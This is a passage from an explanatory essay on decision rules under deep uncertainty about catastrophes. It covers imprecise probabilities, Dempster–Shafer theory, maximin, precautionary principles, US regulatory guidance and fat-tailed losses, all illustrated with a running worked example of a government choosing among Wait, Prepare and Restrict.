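Suppose the official puts 95% of the weight on the doubters' probability and 5% on the worried group's. With a straight φ, the expected losses average 11.1 for Wait and 14.5 for Prepare, so the official waits. This is the same as using a single probability of 1.1%. Now suppose the official squares each expected loss before averaging, which makes the 200 for Wait count much more heavily. The averages are then about 2,001 for Wait and 509 for Prepare, so the official prepares. The beliefs are the same in both calculations. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation of beliefs from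 attitudes to ambiguity as a key feature of their model. As aversion to ambiguity becomes extreme, the model turns into maxmin expected utility.

Attitudes to ambiguity can matter a lot in practice. Millner, Heal and Simon Dietz applied the smooth model to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. Aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity increased the benefits of cutting emissions, in some cases dramatically. In other settings, ambiguity aversion can make the best level of cuts lower.

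In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) later developed a version for people who believe that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. That belief is more plausible for river floods than for a threat with no historical record.

### Higher stakes, wider range

The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed that the width of the range should depend on what is at stake. In Hill's account, a person holds several ranges, one inside another, and has more confidence in the wider ones. Decisions with higher stakes require more confidence, so the person should use a wider range for them.

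Suppose the official is fairly confident that the probability is between 0.5% and 1.5%, but is highly confident only that it is between 0.12% and 20%. If every loss in the example were a thousand times smaller, the official could use the narrow range, and Wait would be best at every probability in it. With the losses at full size, the official would use the wide range and would prepare, because preparing has the smallest worst-case expected loss over that range. Someone who minimises expected loss using a single probability would make the same choice in both cases, because multiplying every loss by the same number does not change the thresholds.

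Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had suggested a similar rule in 1982. As *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes it, people rate the reliability of each probability distribution, discard those that are not reliable enough, and apply the worst-case test to the rest. Hill adds that the stakes should determine how many to keep. This fits the common intuition that a guess is good enough for choosing a restaurant but not a reactor design. But someone still has to decide how fast the range should widen as the stakes rise, and people who want a precaution will have a reason to exaggerate the stakes.

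### Who sets the ends

An official who uses a range has to choose its two endpoints, which may be as hard to defend as a single probability. In the worked example, every policy's expected loss rises with p, so an official who uses maxmin expected utility considers only the top of the range. If the official extends the range to include one adviser's estimate of 90%, the largest expected losses become 900 for Wait, 370 for Prepare and 345 for Restrict. That one estimate changes the official's choice to Restrict, no matter how many other people say 0.12%.

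By the same arithmetic, the official chooses Prepare whenever the upper end of the range is between 1.67% and 82.9%, and so doesn't have to justify choosing 20% over 15% or 30%. The exact upper end still matters when it is close to a threshold or when extreme opinions are hard to exclude.

If the range runs from 0% to 100%, all three policies are E-admissible, so Levi's rule does not narrow the choice. An official using maxmin expected utility chooses Restrict, just as someone who ignored probabilities would. Heal and Millner also cite work on pollution policy that found that the more distributions a policy has to be robust to, the lower its expected payoff.

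Worse, an official whose range is 0% to 100% cannot learn. A committee member who starts at 0% or 100% stays there whatever the evidence, and there are always members at every number in between, so the range never narrows. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted that complete ignorance has this consequence and recommended starting with a slightly narrower range, which makes learning possible, though someone must still choose how much narrower. The official who starts at 0.12% to 20% can learn, but needs strong evidence to reach a firm answer under Levi's rule. Prepare becomes the only admissible policy if the combined likelihood ratio is in the narrow window between about 14 and 19, where the doubters and the worried would both favour it.

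Weights make the ends of the range less important, since an outlying opinion can stay in the set with very little influence. A Bayesian will ask why an official who can assign weights doesn't use them to average the probabilities into one number. Heal and Millner answer that the distributions usually come from data, while the weights are personal judgements. The smooth model lets people be more cautious about the weights, so the official still makes a subjective choice but makes it openly.

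### Turning down a sure gain

Elga's objection is that people who use ranges can throw money away. Suppose someone's probability that it will rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10% to 80%. They know that they will receive two offers, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who accepts both bets gains $5 whatever the weather. But the expected gain from bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and from bet B it runs from −$7.50 to $10. A person who judges each bet separately by its worst expected result will refuse both. No single probability would justify both refusals, because refusing A is best only if the probability of rain is above 60% and refusing B is best only if it is below 40%. Levi's rule at least permits both, because each refusal is best under some probability in the range.

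A government could make the same mistake if it doesn't know whether its climate will become wetter or drier. It might reject a flood wall because the climate could become drier, then reject a reservoir because the climate could become wetter, even though building both would be worth the cost in either case.

Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. People could bet according to the midpoint of their range (45% here), but then they might as well have a single probability. They could let each choice narrow their range, so that refusing bet A leaves them with 60% to 80% and they accept bet B. But by that reasoning, putting on a raincoat should make a person more confident of rain. They could also plan their choices together and stick to the plan. Elga replies that an earlier refusal gives someone who cares only about money no reason to treat bet B differently, since B's payoffs are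 the same either way. He concludes that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities.

Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, pointed out a gap in Elga's argument. One kind of rule for imprecise probabilities does forbid refusing both bets, as Elga acknowledged in an erratum. Chandler also argues that Elga's principle is stronger than it needs to be, and that at least one imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker one. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele object that the rule Chandler, Sahlin and Weirich rely on has strange consequences in other problems. They think a rule may merely permit both refusals. Levi had accepted this result long before, arguing that nobody is obliged to use the same probability in two separate decisions.

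Elga's case is a good reason not to judge precautions one at a time. Building both the wall and the reservoir beats building neither at every probability, so if the government considers them in a single budget, even an official who looks only at the worst expected result will build both. Governments often can't budget this way because different departments decide in different years. However, other people usually rely on a government's plans, which gives it a reason to keep to them that Elga's bettor lacks.

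### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can increase uncertainty when probabilities are imprecise, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrated it with a painted coin, and a test that may be mislabelled has the same structure. Suppose that exactly half of a factory's batches are contaminated, and that a test detects contamination perfectly, but somebody may have swapped the labels "contaminated" and "clean" on its display. Nobody has any idea how likely a swap is, so its probability ranges from 0% to 100%.

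Before the test, the probability that a batch is contaminated is exactly 50%. If the display then reads "contaminated", the batch is contaminated if the display's labels are right and clean if somebody swapped them. The probability of contamination is now the probability that the labels are right, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. A reading of "clean" would produce the same range, so the inspector knows before looking that either reading will replace a precise 50% with complete uncertainty.

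White thought this showed that something was wrong with imprecise probabilities, because people who know what they will think tomorrow should already think it today. In practice, an inspector who goes by worst cases might also prefer not to look at a free test result, because they would value a $100 bet on contamination at $50 before the test and at nothing after it.

Defenders reply that the reading is relevant. A committee member who thinks the labels are probably right should take "contaminated" as evidence of contamination, and one who thinks they are probably wrong should take it as evidence against. Only a member who gives the labels exactly a 50% chance of being right should ignore it. Before the test, these members disagreed about the labels but agreed about the batch. After the reading, their disagreement about the labels leads them to disagree about the batch too.

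The two readings also leave the inspector in different states, even though the range is 0% to 100% after both. If the inspector later learns that the labels were right, "contaminated" will mean that the batch is certainly contaminated and "clean" that it certainly isn't. The full set of probabilities includes this connection, but the interval leaves it out. This answers much of White's complaint about belief. It doesn't fully justify the worst-case rule, because an inspector following that rule would still avoid free information, which is strange.

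### Belief and Plausibility

Another approach, called Dempster–Shafer theory or evidence theory, is to measure the evidence for a claim and the evidence against it separately. In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends this for AI because there is hardly any record of AI catastrophes.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The person's Belief in a star on the next roll is 1/6, because they know of only one face with a star. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might also have stars. Asked for a probability, the person might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the faces they have seen. Belief measures the support for a claim, Plausibility is one minus the support for its opposite, and the gap between them is ignorance.

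Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The probability is C/(C + N), which does not depend on I at all. As a result, two very different judgements can give the same probability of catastrophe:

| Judgement [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
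|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, while the second knows almost nothing. In the worked example, if an official treats Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range, the first expert's judgement leads to Prepare. The second expert's judgement makes all three policies E-admissible, and maxmin expected utility then favours Restrict. The second expert's 25% is also very sensitive to C, since raising C from 0.001 to 0.004 would bring it to 57%.

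People can also disagree less than their probabilities suggest. Lohn constructs an example in which a sceptic and a concerned expert give probabilities of 0.1% and 25% but have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. They differ only in how much evidence they see against it. To find out whether real experts differ in this way, Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask them how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This would be easy to try, though Lohn concedes that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had less practice giving them than giving probabilities.

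### Sources that contradict each other

Evidence theory can give unreasonable results when analysts combine sources that disagree sharply. The usual method, Dempster's rule, multiplies the two sources' numbers together, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another doctor is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The doctors agree only on the tumour, and the product of their numbers for it is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else as contradictory and scales 0.0001 up to 1. The combined judgement is that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

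One remedy, Yager's rule, is to count the contradictions as ignorance instead of discarding them. The analyst then has a Belief of 0.0001 in a tumour and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance, which at least reflects the conflict. The absurd result depended on treating both doctors as infallible even though they contradicted each other, so another remedy is to discount each source for unreliability before combining them, as Lohn does in some examples. If the analyst trusts each doctor 90% and counts the rest as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about 47% in meningitis, 47% in concussion and 1% in a tumour.

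The choice of rule can matter less than what the experts mean by their numbers. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% express certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief and Plausibility of 0.042, while Yager's gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. An official in the worked example would prepare under either rule. But if the remainder expresses ignorance, the experts do not contradict each other, and both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. An official who planned for the worst expected loss would then restrict.

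## Planning for the worst case: maximin and the precautionary principle

Some rules for choosing under deep uncertainty don't require even a rough range for the probability that the threat is real. The simplest is maximin, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, it needs only a list of what could happen under each option.

### Two answers from one rule

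In the worked example, every policy does worst if the threat is real. But there are two ways to describe how badly it does.

| Policy | Worst expected loss | Worst final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prepare | 410 | 1,010 |
| Restrict | 350 | 1,300 |

An official who compares expected losses should choose Restrict, because 350 is the smallest number in its column. An official who minimises expected loss using a single probability would choose Restrict only if that probability were above 82.9%, whereas one who uses maximin would choose it even if they thought the probability was 0.12%.

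An official who compares final losses should choose Wait. No policy rules the catastrophe out, so the worst outcome under each is the catastrophe plus whatever the government spent trying to prevent it. Wait costs nothing, so its worst outcome is the least bad.

Maximin therefore gives no answer until someone decides how to describe the outcomes. The example treats the chance that a policy fails as known, so the official averages over it to get expected losses and applies worst-case reasoning only to whether the threat is real. Separating chance from ignorance in this way is sensible, but it is the official's choice and maximin does not require it.

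Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse maximin's choice. If Restrict always prevented the catastrophe, its worst final loss would be 300, and maximin would choose it in both columns. If it failed once in a million times, its worst final loss would return to 1,300, and the official comparing final losses would again choose to wait.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagined a New Yorker with two job offers: a dull, badly paid job in New York and a very good one in Chicago that starts the next day, so taking it means flying there. The worst result of staying is a poor job, while the worst result of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never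 cross a street or drive over a bridge.

Harsanyi objected that maximin lets an event decide the whole choice, however unlikely the event is. An official who applies it to the expected losses in the worked example would choose Restrict, at a loss of 300, even if the chance of a real threat were one in a billion. Harsanyi recalled that maximin and related rules prevailed among decision theorists from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until cases like these led most of them to prefer expected utility.

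Harsanyi was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who had given maximin a central place in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what institutions people would agree to if they did not know their own position in society. He thought they would use maximin, and so would judge a society by how it treats its worst-off members. Harsanyi thought they should assume they were equally likely to be anyone. Equal probabilities are easier to defend here than for an unknown threat, because people can be counted, while possible futures can be divided up in many ways.

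Rawls did not recommend maximin for ordinary decisions. He thought it made sense only when three conditions hold:

- People have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
- They care little about anything they could gain beyond what the maximin option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Harsanyi's traveller does not meet the first two of Rawls's conditions, because airlines have long safety records and the traveller wants the Chicago job very much. So the example is a good argument against using maximin everywhere, but not against using it where Rawls's conditions hold.

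Harsanyi granted that maximin gives reasonable answers, but only in situations where maximising expected utility would do about as well. He was largely right, because if people gained nothing beyond the guaranteed minimum, the option that guaranteed it would be at least as good as any other, whatever the probability.

Usually people care at least a little about the extra gains, and then the choice between maximin and minimising expected loss matters most when protection is expensive. Suppose that Restrict cost 20 instead of 300 and always worked. Anyone using maximin would choose it, and so would anyone who minimised expected loss and thought the threat more than 2.5% likely to be real. The doubters would still rather wait, but using maximin would raise their expected loss by only about 19, compared with about 299 at the original cost.

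People can also focus on the worst case for different reasons. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. If scientists established that the threat in the worked example had exactly a 1% chance of being real, an official who was cautious only because of the ambiguity should wait, but a risk-avoiding official might still choose Prepare.

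### Weak and strong precaution

Worst-case reasoning entered environmental law mainly through the precautionary principle, which has no single wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. The weaker, from the Rio Declaration adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The stronger, from a 1998 meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin, says that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect.

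*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a still more demanding version that deals only with catastrophes. All three versions specify a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a response.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Short of full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures |
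| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
| Catastrophe version | A catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out the activity or significantly restrict it |

Few people would reject the Rio version, which rules out the argument that a government should do nothing because nobody has proved that the threat is real. But it doesn't settle the dispute in the worked example, because the doubters argue instead that Prepare is not cost-effective, since they think it costs about fourteen times what it is worth. The catastrophe version would settle the dispute by requiring both groups to restrict, as long as they agreed that the mechanism was plausible.

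The principle can also serve as a decision rule, a procedural requirement or a standard of proof. A decision rule selects a policy, while a procedural requirement limits how officials may reach a decision. The Wingspread statement, for example, requires them to consider alternatives, including taking no action. The principle sets a standard of proof when, for instance, a regulator demands strong evidence of safety before allowing a new chemical.

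Legal texts do not always make clear which role the precautionary principle is meant to play. Carter and Peterson cite article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as an example of its use as a decision rule, but they find the article unhelpfully vague. A vague principle can still help limit bad arguments, but it is much less useful to an official choosing between Prepare and Restrict.

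### Precautions carry risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including the precautions it is supposed to require. A regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from unknown side effects but leaves other patients without a treatment. If a possible harm is enough to rule out an action, the regulator may neither approve the drug nor delay it.

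Tyler Cowen's argument that AI could help with other existential risks raises the same difficulty. If his argument is at all plausible, restricting AI could also contribute to a catastrophe, so the strong precautionary principle would forbid both AI and the restriction. People who think the principle gives a clear answer have usually considered the risks on only one side.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replied that precautions should be proportional to the threat, and divided proportionality into two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution does not also forbid it. Efficiency favours the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

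In the worked example, suppose the principle requires officials to prevent any plausible loss of 200 or more. They would have to act against the threat, which could cause a loss of 1,000, but they could not choose Restrict, which causes a loss of 300. This version therefore fails Steel's first test as a reason to restrict. If officials raise the trigger to 500, the possible loss from the threat is still above it but the loss from Restrict is not, so the principle can support Restrict without contradiction.

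This is a good answer to the claim that the principle must always be paralysing, but it leaves some hard choices. Prepare also passes the consistency test and costs far less than Restrict, but it prevents fewer catastrophes. The official therefore has to decide how much protection is enough before using efficiency to choose between them. And if the restriction itself might plausibly cause a catastrophe, changing the trigger from 200 to 500 won't help. The official would have to demand stronger evidence, then show that the evidence for the original threat meets the new standard and the evidence for the danger of restricting does not.

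Sunstein later proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. The legal scholar Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, sets out its versions in order of strictness:

- Regulators must take even very unlikely catastrophes into account. If this means including them in an expected-loss calculation, the doubters can still wait.
- Regulators should also buy a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, and the size of the margin should depend on its price. The doubters might then pay more for Prepare than the 0.72 they expect it to save, though paying 10 would need a very large margin.
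- Sometimes regulators should identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. This comes close to maximin, and none of the three policies in the example fully achieves it.

Farber reports that Sunstein has since endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, with safeguards against unwise use. Sunstein had objected to a rule that applies to every possible harm. His objection applies less to a rule limited to a few extreme cases, because most precautions do not themselves threaten a catastrophe, but someone still has to identify those cases.

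### Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify them in a 2006 paper, *A Core Precautionary Principle*. Gardiner took over Rawls's three conditions for maximin and added one of his own. Officials should plan for the worst case if:

1. they have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount the ones they have;
2. they care relatively little about what they would give up by choosing the safest option;
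3. the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes;
4. the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Climate change illustrates these conditions. Scientists with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) associate deep uncertainty with the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet if warming passes 3°C, which fits the first condition. Sea levels could eventually rise by tens of metres, which fits the third. Farber also quotes the panel's judgement that warming far above the expected range is extremely unlikely but cannot be ruled out, which at least partly meets the fourth.

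The second condition is the most open to dispute. People who think cutting emissions would only slightly reduce future growth may accept it, while people who expect the cuts to keep poor countries poor will not. This disagreement is about the value and cost of policies, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on the climate science.

In the worked example, Gardiner's principle does not recommend Restrict. The government would care a lot about spending 300, which is almost a third of the cost of the catastrophe. Restrict also leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe if the threat is real, so even the safest option could have an unacceptable outcome. The fully effective version of Restrict that costs 20 would fit the principle much better. Gardiner's conditions therefore avoid the worst results of plain maximin but leave officials without an answer in many cases where protection is costly or incomplete.

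*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that the precautionary principle has a core and disputes Gardiner's claim that his version matches people's intuitions about the main environmental cases. The paper instead offers several precautionary practices from navigation, and denies that such practices can be ranked from weak to strong. If the paper is right, an official might do better to learn a set of safety habits than to look for the conditions under which a single rule applies.

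### Who decides which threats are realistic?

Under Gardiner's fourth condition, officials don't have to plan for every imaginable disaster. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars who disagree about almost everything else in the precautionary principle agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. But people with different priors may disagree about which threats are realistic.

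One way to apply the test is to set a minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, the threat in the worked example is realistic for the worried group but not for the doubters, so the two groups disagree as before. A minimum of 0.1% would get both groups to treat the threat as realistic, but the doubters would have good reason to oppose that minimum because they would know what it commits them to.

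A minimum probability also fits badly with Gardiner's first condition. Officials who can reliably tell whether a threat's probability is above 1% know something about how likely it is. They could express that knowledge as a range and apply a decision rule for imprecise probabilities, instead of using it only to decide whether the threat qualifies.

The minimum also creates a sudden jump in policy. Suppose an official ignores threats below 1% and applies maximin to the expected losses of all others. At 0.9% the official waits, and at 1.1% the official restricts, even though the expected loss at 1.1% is about 301 for Restrict and 11 for Wait. If the official minimized expected loss instead, the policy would change only where the two options are equally good, so a small error in the probability near that point would add little to the expected loss. Harsanyi's continuity objection therefore still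 applies, but at the official's chosen minimum rather than at a probability of zero.

Another approach is to ask whether the threat is consistent with well-established science and whether anyone can explain the steps that would lead to it. People can agree about this and still disagree about probability. A geologist might accept that a particular fault could produce a huge earthquake but think it almost certainly won't this century. The doubters in the worked example could accept that the threat has a plausible mechanism, since 0.12% is not zero.

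This version of the test works best for threats that follow from familiar science. With a new technology, people may disagree about whether a proposed mechanism is plausible for much the same reasons they disagree about its probability. Someone who doubts several steps in a long argument that AI could cause a catastrophe could call the mechanism either implausible or plausible but unlikely.

So contested priors still matter, though in a coarser form. Two people need to agree only on which side of a line a threat falls, which is often easier than agreeing on its probability. But the placement of the line affects the decision much more than a small difference in probability would, so people on both sides have a strong reason to fight over it.

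### Catastrophes in US regulatory analysis

US agencies face a version of this problem when they write major regulations. Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how they should compare costs and benefits. Under the 2003 version, agencies that cannot quantify an uncertainty may present several plausible scenarios without numerical probabilities, along with any information that might help show which is most likely. If the uncertainty could change the conclusion, they should consider doing more research before they regulate.

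Farber complains that this passage doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them afterwards. His article, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes new instructions based on the federal rules for environmental impact statements, because agencies and courts already know how to use them. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), his post on the law blog Legal Planet, gives the wording. An agency would have to state that it cannot quantify the likelihood of an outcome, explain why the outcome matters, summarise the credible evidence and evaluate the effects using generally accepted methods. It would have to include unlikely catastrophes if the analysis is supported by credible scientific evidence and is not "based on pure conjecture". This is another realism test, but agencies and courts have experience applying it.

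Farber also wants agencies to consider formal decision rules, and finds one called α-maxmin especially attractive. Officials who use it take a weighted average of the worst and best expected results in their range, with a weight of α on the worst and 1 − α on the best. A higher α means more pessimism. If the official in the worked example uses the range from 0.12% to 20%, Prepare is the best policy whenever α is above about 8%.

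If the official claims to know nothing and uses the full range from 0% to 100%, then with α at one half the averages are 500 for Wait, 210 for Prepare and 325 for Restrict. These equal the expected losses for someone who thinks the threat has a 50% chance of being real. Any other α also matches some probability, so an official who declined to choose a probability has in effect chosen one by choosing α.

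Farber would see an advantage here, because α is openly a judgement about how cautious to be, and elected officials can make that judgement themselves instead of leaving it inside a technical model. They need only decide which best and worst cases are worth considering and how pessimistic to be in weighing them. The choice of cases again depends on which outcomes are realistic.

The same institute published a rival proposal that month, *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022). Phillips-Robins also wanted Circular A-4 to cover catastrophes, and noted that no public US regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of preventing pandemics, bioterrorism or hostile AI. But Phillips-Robins rejected the precautionary principle and wanted agencies to keep using numerical cost-benefit analysis, adding a careful written justification where the numbers depend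 on tiny probabilities of huge losses.

Phillips-Robins went further and called deep uncertainty an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. People may say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the subway to work, which they would not do if they thought an attack likely. The argument shows that people cannot avoid acting on some view of the risk, but not that they have a single probability in mind. Taking the subway shows only that a commuter puts the probability below some level.

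The more practical argument against Farber is that US government agencies are unlikely to replace cost-benefit analysis because it is so well established. Farber's reform partly allows for this, since it adds to the existing analysis and uses methods economists would recognise.

OMB revised the circular in November 2023. The 2003 version assumed by default that society is risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing $100 million counted the same as a certain loss of $1 million. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the new version dropped this default and assumed that people are risk-averse. The revised circular also gave a formula in which the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4% when a person's income rises by 1%.

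The change would have made a large difference for severe losses. A 1% chance of losing 90% of one's income has an expected loss of 0.9% of income, but the formula treats it as equivalent to a certain loss of about 3.7%. An agency could therefore justify spending roughly four times the expected loss to remove the risk. However, the formula accounts for risk aversion but not ambiguity, and an agency still needs an estimate of the probability to use it.

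The 2023 draft dealt with catastrophe only briefly. In its comments, LawAI welcomed a footnote that encouraged analysts to consider whether regulations involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. But it wanted OMB to say clearly that very unlikely catastrophes count among the important effects of a regulation, and to give more guidance on what to do when models disagree, a subject the draft had mostly left to another footnote.

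In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 text (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), the economist Cordes confirms the return to the 2003 version and considers it still useful but in need of updating. OMB does not appear to have revised it again by November 2026.

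An agency facing the situation in the worked example today could therefore present "the threat is real" and "the threat is not real" as two scenarios, describe the evidence for each, and recommend more research. The circular has no rule for choosing among Wait, Prepare and Restrict if that research doesn't narrow the disagreement between the doubters and the worried.

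## Very small probabilities of very large losses

In the worked example, every catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000. Real catastrophes vary in size, and for some threats most of the expected loss comes from events so large and rare that nobody has recorded one. An official who wants to minimise expected loss must then estimate the probability of such events with hardly any evidence.

### Fat tails

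Many everyday quantities are rarely far from their average. Adult heights, for example, roughly follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. Under this distribution, a result at least three standard deviations above the average has a probability of about 1 in 740. For a result at least six standard deviations above, the probability is about 1 in a billion.

Losses from disasters can behave very differently. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the probability of a loss greater than x is

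x^(−a)

and the mean loss is a/(a − 1), provided that a is greater than 1. A smaller a means a fatter tail. When a is 2, doubling x divides the probability by four, however large x already is.

| a | Mean loss | Probability of a loss above 1,000 | Share of the mean that comes from losses above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 | Practically all |

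When a is 1, losses between 1 and 10 add about 2.3 to the mean, losses between 10 and 100 add another 2.3, and every further tenfold range adds the same amount.

Such differences in a are too small to detect reliably from scarce data. A record of 100 disasters should include about eight losses above 10 if a is 1.1 and ten if a is 1, yet the mean loss is 11 in the first case and infinite in the second. Averaging the recorded losses doesn't help much either. If a is 1.1, half the mean comes from losses so large that they occur only about once in 2,000 disasters, and a record of 100 will probably contain none.

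The best policy can depend on the tail exponent, a. Suppose that a catastrophe in the worked example costs at least 500 and that its size follows a Pareto distribution with this exponent. If a is 2, the mean loss is 1,000 and nothing changes. If a is 1.1, the mean is 5,500, and the worried should switch from Prepare to Restrict, which now has an expected loss of 355, against 450 for Prepare. If a is 1.03, the mean is about 17,000, and even the doubters should prepare, although they still think there is only a 0.12% chance that the threat is real.

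### The dismal theorem

Fat tails are also hard to avoid when people learn about catastrophes from limited experience. Weitzman (2009) based what he called the dismal theorem on this observation in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He asked how much consumption people today should give up to provide one more guaranteed unit in about two centuries. The answer depends on how poor people might be by then, because an extra unit is worth more to poorer people.

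Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let y = ln C. Economists often assume that the marginal utility of consumption, the value of an extra unit, is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Marginal utility also equals e^(−ηy), so it rises exponentially as y falls. The amount people should give up today for an extra unit of future consumption is proportional to expected marginal utility, E[e^(−ηy)].

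If y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this average is finite:

E[e^(−ηy)] = e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

But nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from n past observations, and several values will fit the data reasonably well. A Bayesian therefore averages the bell curves for all possible values of s, giving more weight to those that fit better. Large values of s get little weight, but they make extreme outcomes far more likely, so they fatten the tail of the combined curve. The result is a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as fast as |y|^(−(n + k)), where k represents the strength of prior knowledge.

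The expectation multiplies marginal utility, which grows exponentially, by a probability that shrinks only polynomially. The table shows this for η = 2 and n + k = 10, leaving out constants.

| Fall in log consumption | Consumption left | Marginal utility | Weight in the tail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/148 of today's | 22,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1/22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.05 |
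| 20 | 1/485,000,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 23,000 |

More data make n larger and delay the point at which the exponential dominates, but it eventually does for any finite number of observations, so the expectation is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that no sacrifice today would be too great for one more sure unit in the future.

Nobody could survive on the amounts in this table, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption. He based it on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and extended the idea to the value of civilisation. If η is 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption when this value is 100 times a person's consumption, and about 0.1% when it is 1,000 times.

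The expectation is now finite, but the answer depends on the floor. Weitzman calculated that if the value is 1,000, people should be willing to pay about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The same formula gives 33% if the value is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000. People have little basis for choosing among these values.

Weitzman called the theorem a kind of "generalized precautionary principle", but it uses expected utility rather than maximin. He also thought it made a separate theory of ambiguity aversion less necessary, at least for catastrophes without a clear upper limit. Someone who averages over unknown probabilities in the ordinary way may become extremely cautious even without ambiguity aversion.

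### Nordhaus's critique

William Nordhaus, the economist who developed the DICE climate model, argued that the theorem depends on very special assumptions. One is that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. He thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

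The theorem also holds only if the tail is heavy enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. Nordhaus examined past economic disasters, including falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Assuming a Pareto distribution, he estimated exponents from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the data and the minimum size of fall counted. If η is 2, marginal utility grows with the square of the factor by which consumption shrinks, so its expected value is finite for any exponent above 2.

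Nordhaus concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply. This evidence is useful but limited, because the two lowest estimates have margins of error that extend below 2 and none of these disasters ruined every country at once.

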